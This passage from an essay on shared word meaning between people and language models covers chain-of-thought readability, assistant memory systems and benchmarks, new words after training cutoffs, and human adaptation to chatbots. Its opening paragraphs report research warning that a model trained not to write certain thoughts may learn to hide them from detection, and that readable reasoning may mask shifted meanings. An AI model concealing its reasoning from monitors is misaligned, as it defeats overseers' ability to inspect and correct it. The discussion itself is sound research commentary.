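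Another is that developers push the reasoning towards ordinary language. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples after R1-Zero's reasoning had proved hard to read, and rewarded V3.2 for keeping to one language. Anthropic has said that it applied reinforcement learning directly to the reasoning of earlier Claude models, and that later models learned from that reasoning before their own reinforcement learning. Claude's readability is therefore weak evidence about what happens when nobody intervenes. To find out, we would need to compare two versions of the same large model that differ only in this kind of training.

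Pressure on the reasoning may sometimes make it stranger. The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* suggests that o3's reasoning became strange because it formed under such pressure, and notes that later OpenAI models are less odd. This is speculation, but o3's long repetitions seem to have appeared mostly during safety training, after the meaning of "watchers" had shifted. If so, the two oddities had different causes, and removing the repetitions would not restore the word's usual meaning.

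Even when training pressure makes a model's language readable, it may fix only the wording. In Lee and colleagues' game, rewarding probable English produced a readable caption that omitted the colour of the jacket, and restoring that detail required the picture. Reasoning about a proof or a plan often has no picture to compare it with, so a developer who rewards readable reasoning could get clear sentences whose words the model uses with different meanings. A related danger, Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn, is that a model trained not to write certain thoughts may simply learn to avoid detection.

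## After training and after the chat ends: what a model retains

Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed, so its language no longer drifts. But a user's community keeps coining words that were not in the model's training data, and a user who has agreed on a meaning with an assistant in one chat may expect it to hold in the next.

### One agreed word in several chats

Suppose Dana tells an assistant that a "short" summary means one under a page. Weeks later she changes her mind and wants a single paragraph. The length of the summary she gets depends on what the software puts in the model's context window.

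| When Dana asks for a short summary | What the context window holds | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after explaining | Her explanation | Under a page |
| Much later in the same chat, after the early text has dropped out | Nothing about "short" | Whatever the model usually treats as short |
| In a new chat, without a memory feature | Nothing about "short" | The same |
| In a new chat, with a stored note | "Short: under a page" | Under a page |
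| After she changes her mind, if the software keeps both notes | Two definitions | Either length |

Two people can remember an agreement after they part, sometimes for months, but the model's side of an agreement lasts only as long as the text does. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context*, call the second case in the table context window overflow. Developers can enlarge the window, but processing more text costs more. They can have the model summarize earlier turns, but the summary may leave out the detail Dana cares about. They can also store text elsewhere and retrieve it when it seems relevant, but this depends on retrieving the right text.

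### What ChatGPT stores

ChatGPT can carry Dana's definition of "short" into a new chat through saved memories or through a separate setting that lets it draw on past chats. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, saved memories are details a user has explicitly asked it to remember. ChatGPT doesn't retain everything from past chats, so OpenAI advises people to save anything they always want it to keep in mind. If Dana explained "short" only in passing, her definition might not carry over.

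Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a background process called "dreaming", which picks out useful information from a user's chats. In OpenAI's own tests, which the article reports, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences rose from 55.3% to 71.3%. Dana's definition is closer to a preference than a fact, so the preference figure is more relevant, and 71.3% leaves a lot of room for error.

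A stored definition can also remain after a user deletes the chat that explains it. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* told users that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations", and OpenAI still warns that deleting a chat may leave behind a memory created from it. To remove information completely, users have to delete it from their saved memories, the memory summary, old chats, stored files and connected apps. If Dana corrects only the saved memory, ChatGPT could still pick up the old meaning of "short" from an old chat.

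### Replacing an old meaning

Developers often test memory systems with LongMemEval, which asks questions about a long series of chats the system has processed. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports published scores between 68% and 85%. *Cognis* (2026) describes a system that correctly answered 92.3% of questions about changed information, and attributes this result to replacing outdated notes instead of adding new ones beside them. Such a system could probably handle one change like Dana's.

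But LongMemEval's grading instructions, reproduced in *HEAMS* (2026), accept an answer that repeats outdated information as long as it also gives the updated answer. An assistant that listed both of Dana's definitions could pass, although it can't follow both when it writes a summary.

Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built a stricter test called Memora. They simulated ten people's chats with an assistant over a week, a month and a quarter, during which the people's preferences, activities and goals changed. Each question has a list of items that the answer should include, and it may also have a list of outdated items that the answer should leave out. The score is

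max(0, P − λ · (1 − A)),

where P is the share of required items the answer includes, A is the share of outdated items it leaves out, and λ is the number of outdated items divided by the number of items on both lists. For Dana's summary, there is one required item (a paragraph) and one outdated item (under a page), so λ is 0.5. An answer that gives both definitions has a P of 1 and an A of 0, and scores 0.5. An answer that gives only the new one scores 1.

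The researchers tested six memory systems. The penalty for outdated information took away about an eighth of the points the systems had earned for required items on the week-long histories, and more than a quarter on the three-month histories. The researchers also examined 25 faulty recommendations and found that in 16 of them, the system had failed to drop an outdated preference. For example, a system suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

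Models that read the chats directly, without a memory system, lost fewer points to outdated information as the histories grew, but only because they missed much of the relevant information altogether. The longer histories did not fit in the context window.

These results are compatible with the 92.3% on LongMemEval, because a question there involves about two changes, while the quarter-long Memora questions involve about fifteen on average. All six systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small and old model, to write their answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well ChatGPT's own memory works. They do show that a system can keep storing more information while becoming less reliable about which of it is still true.

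### Applying a meaning to the right person

Dana's colleague Ben may mean something else by "short". People deal with this by tying each agreement to the partner they made it with, as the tangram directors did when they started again with a newcomer. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether memory systems can do something similar in a group chat. In one of its examples, "token" means a unit of text to people discussing language models, but a login credential to people designing a computer system.

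They had GPT-5 write long workplace chats between simulated employees, then asked questions on behalf of particular employees. Some questions used the asker's own term for something a colleague had called by another name. Others asked about decisions the group had changed.

| System | All questions | Ambiguous terms | Changed decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 46.0% | 37.7% | 17.8% |
| HippoRAG | 39.7% | 30.2% | 27.1% |
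| Mem0 | 25.7% | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Keyword search of the original messages | 43.2% | 14.2% | 25.2% |

Developers designed these memory systems for a single user. When two statements conflict, they tend to treat the later one as a correction. If Dana says "short" means a paragraph and Ben then says it means a page, the system may replace her definition with his. Hindsight did best on ambiguous terms because it combines notes from several messages, which helps it connect different names for the same thing. Yang and colleagues think combining notes also makes it retain old decisions.

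Even when a system had retrieved the right message, GPT-5 answered fewer than 40% of the questions about ambiguous terms correctly in nearly every comparison. The message contained the fact, but GPT-5 still had to work out that the asker and the writer were using different words for it.

The scores exaggerate how often memory would fail in practice, because the researchers kept only questions that a baseline system had got wrong. They also used GPT-4o-mini to process the chats for storage, and a better model might have lost less of the content. Still, *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026), a later system that organises its memory around speakers, reached only 47.9% on what appears to be the same test.

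### Remembering too much or too little

Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue that conversational systems face a dilemma over how much to retain. A system that keeps too little loses track of the conversation and contradicts itself, but one that keeps too much may mix up separate contexts. For example, a customer who has reported a software bug may ask about a bill and get more troubleshooting steps. They compare this mixing of contexts to context collapse on social media, where friends, relatives and colleagues all read the same post and the writer can't adapt it to each of them.

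They propose eleven criteria for how a system should handle context, under the name CONTEXT-ALIGN. Five of them bear directly on Dana's case:

- **Separate common ground.** The system keeps what it shares with Dana apart from what it shares with Ben.
- **Memory across conversations.** It carries relevant information into later chats, within the limits of privacy.
- **Accommodation.** It takes in a correction without making Dana repeat everything else.
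- **Repair.** It points out likely misunderstandings and asks about them.
- **Transparency.** Dana can ask what the system is assuming, and correct it.

The other six criteria cover words whose meaning depends on context, keeping track of the moves in a conversation, staying on topic, implied meanings, balancing ethical rules against clear communication, and recognising when audiences or contexts have become mixed. ChatGPT's saved memories partly meet the second and fifth criteria on the list, but the group-chat results suggest that the first is much harder to meet.

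Sterken and Kirkpatrick also argue that a prompt is a poor substitute for common ground. Two people in conversation work out what they are assuming as they go, but a prompt writer has to describe the audience, purpose and tone alone and in advance. Sterken and Kirkpatrick say models then treat the prompt as a fixed frame, even if the user's goals change. This claim is too strong because later messages also enter the context window, and the models that Tan and colleagues tested picked up a group's private names from earlier rounds of its game.

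They are inclined to think that such limits can't be overcome, even in principle, though they allow that they may be wrong. Their dilemma seems to depend more on how well a system labels what it keeps than on how much it keeps. A system could safely store both Dana's and Ben's definitions if each note recorded whose definition it was, what kind of document it applied to and when it was last confirmed.

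Ueno (2026), in *Private Etymology*, proposes a record of this kind for expressions that a person and an assistant come to share. In the main example, the assistant adds a raccoon emoji to a remark that an absurd mishap couldn't be helped. After both have used it this way for a while, the raccoon alone can convey that nobody is to blame. The record would show who proposed the meaning, whether the person accepted it or merely put up with it, and how it later changed. It would also help the assistant decide when to check that the meaning still holds.

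In Ueno's working prototype, a language model classifies the evidence in a conversation, and ordinary code decides whether to update the stored symbol, so an assistant can't establish a meaning just by proposing it. The prototype covers only this step, and Ueno has yet to test whether such records help people and assistants understand each other. If they do, Dana and the assistant could go months without discussing "short" and still agree on what it means, though she would have to tell the assistant when she changed her mind.

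### Words that appear after training

A model can also fall behind on words whose meanings nobody has worked out with it, because people keep inventing words after its training data end. In a 2024 study, Jonathan Zheng and colleagues replaced one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym, and machine translation performance fell by almost half on average, according to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025).

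*KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) collected 4,271 new Korean words and expressions and tested 21 models on them. On average, the 13 commercial models correctly defined 35% of the words from before their training cutoff, but only 11% of those from after it. When the models saw a sentence using the word, they correctly defined 31% of the later words. When they had to choose the right word for a gap in a sentence, they were correct for 83% of the later words. So a model can often tell where a new word fits even when it can't say exactly what the word means.

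Kim and colleagues also let three models from mid-2026 search the web. The table shows how many words each defined correctly.

| Model | Older words, no help | New words, no help | New words, with one example sentence | New words, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 sol | 58% | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 41% | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 33% | 15% | 17% | 52% |

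With search, all three models did better on new words than they had on older words without it. But the search test used only 46 to 55 new words per model. Of the 46 words that were new to all three, there were nine that no model could define even with search. At least one model could define two of those nine from an example sentence, so an example sentence can help when search does not.

Retraining on later text also helps, but with a delay. The next table compares two OpenAI models on words the researchers gathered from the web.

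| Year the word first appeared | GPT-5 (cutoff September 2024) | GPT-5.6 sol (cutoff February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 65% | 69% |
| 2023 | 35% | 56% |
| 2024 | 28% | 57% |
| 2025 | 23% | 42% |
| 2026 | 24% | 26% |

The models did about equally well on words from 2020, so GPT-5.6 sol's large lead on words from 2024 probably comes mostly from its newer training data. It still did worse on words from 2025, even though its data ran past the end of that year. A new word appears in few texts at first, and Kim and colleagues found that models were better at defining words with more recorded uses. Neither model can have learned many of the 2026 words in training, but both could have guessed some from the words' parts, as an English speaker might guess the meaning of "heat-wave pauper", a translation of one of the Korean coinages.

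Search and retraining depend on people continuing to write and talk to one another, but neither requires the model to converse with its user.

Familiar words that take on new meanings may cause more trouble, because the model has no obvious cue to look them up. Kim and colleagues left these words out because it is hard to date when a new meaning catches on. But they describe a similar error, in which a model mistakes an acronym for the ordinary word it spells, as in "taco trade". *CNeo-Bench* (2026) covers old Chinese words with new meanings as well as other new expressions, and the best of its 18 models defined 68% of all the expressions correctly. It doesn't separate changes that came before each model's cutoff from those that came after, so the effect of the cutoff on shifted meanings remains unclear.

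Developers can also teach a model a single word without retraining the rest of the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and trained only those numbers on examples of the concept it stood for. They then asked models what their new words meant. Some answers were "machine-only synonyms", which have the same effect on the model but make no sense to people. One new word stood for single-sentence answers, and one model's synonym for it was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" made that model's replies much shorter. Dana could get her short summaries this way, but the word would confuse her colleagues.

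### When people adapt to the machine

People often change their wording to suit a computer. In 2011, Holly Branigan and colleagues published experiments in which people took turns naming and matching pictures with a partner that followed a script. People reused the partner's names for the pictures more when they believed the partner was a computer rather than a person, and more when the computer seemed less capable.

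According to *A model of rational interlocutors*, speakers choose their wording by weighing how likely a partner is to interpret it correctly against the effort it takes. The model also accounts for experiments in which people spoke more slowly to a voice assistant than to a person. If it is right, people may adapt less to a fluent chatbot than to a crude program, even when the chatbot misunderstands them just as badly.

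People do adapt to language models. In Poelitz and colleagues' study, some helpers started using GPT-4.1's numbers for the puzzle pieces. When models outnumbered people in Chen and colleagues' groups, the people did most of the adapting. These experiments were short, so they do not show whether people keep a model's wording after they stop using the model.

A match reached this way may not be the one people want. If Dana learns to ask for "under 150 words", she changes her wording but keeps her own idea of a short summary, and she gets what she wants with a little extra effort. But suppose she gives up correcting the assistant and, after months of one-page summaries, comes to think of a page as short. Her concept now matches the model's because hers has changed, whereas Rane and colleagues wanted AI systems to learn people's concepts so that the systems could serve people's values.

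Sometimes the person, rather than the model, should change how they use a word, as when someone calls a beech an elm, but Dana has made no such mistake about "short". If many people adopted the same model's answer, human concepts might lose some of the variety that Marti and colleagues found.

Researchers couldn't tell from chat logs which of these had happened to Dana, because she stops correcting the assistant either way. They could find out by asking people to sort summaries into short and not short before they start using an assistant and again some months later, and comparing their answers with those of people who had not used one.
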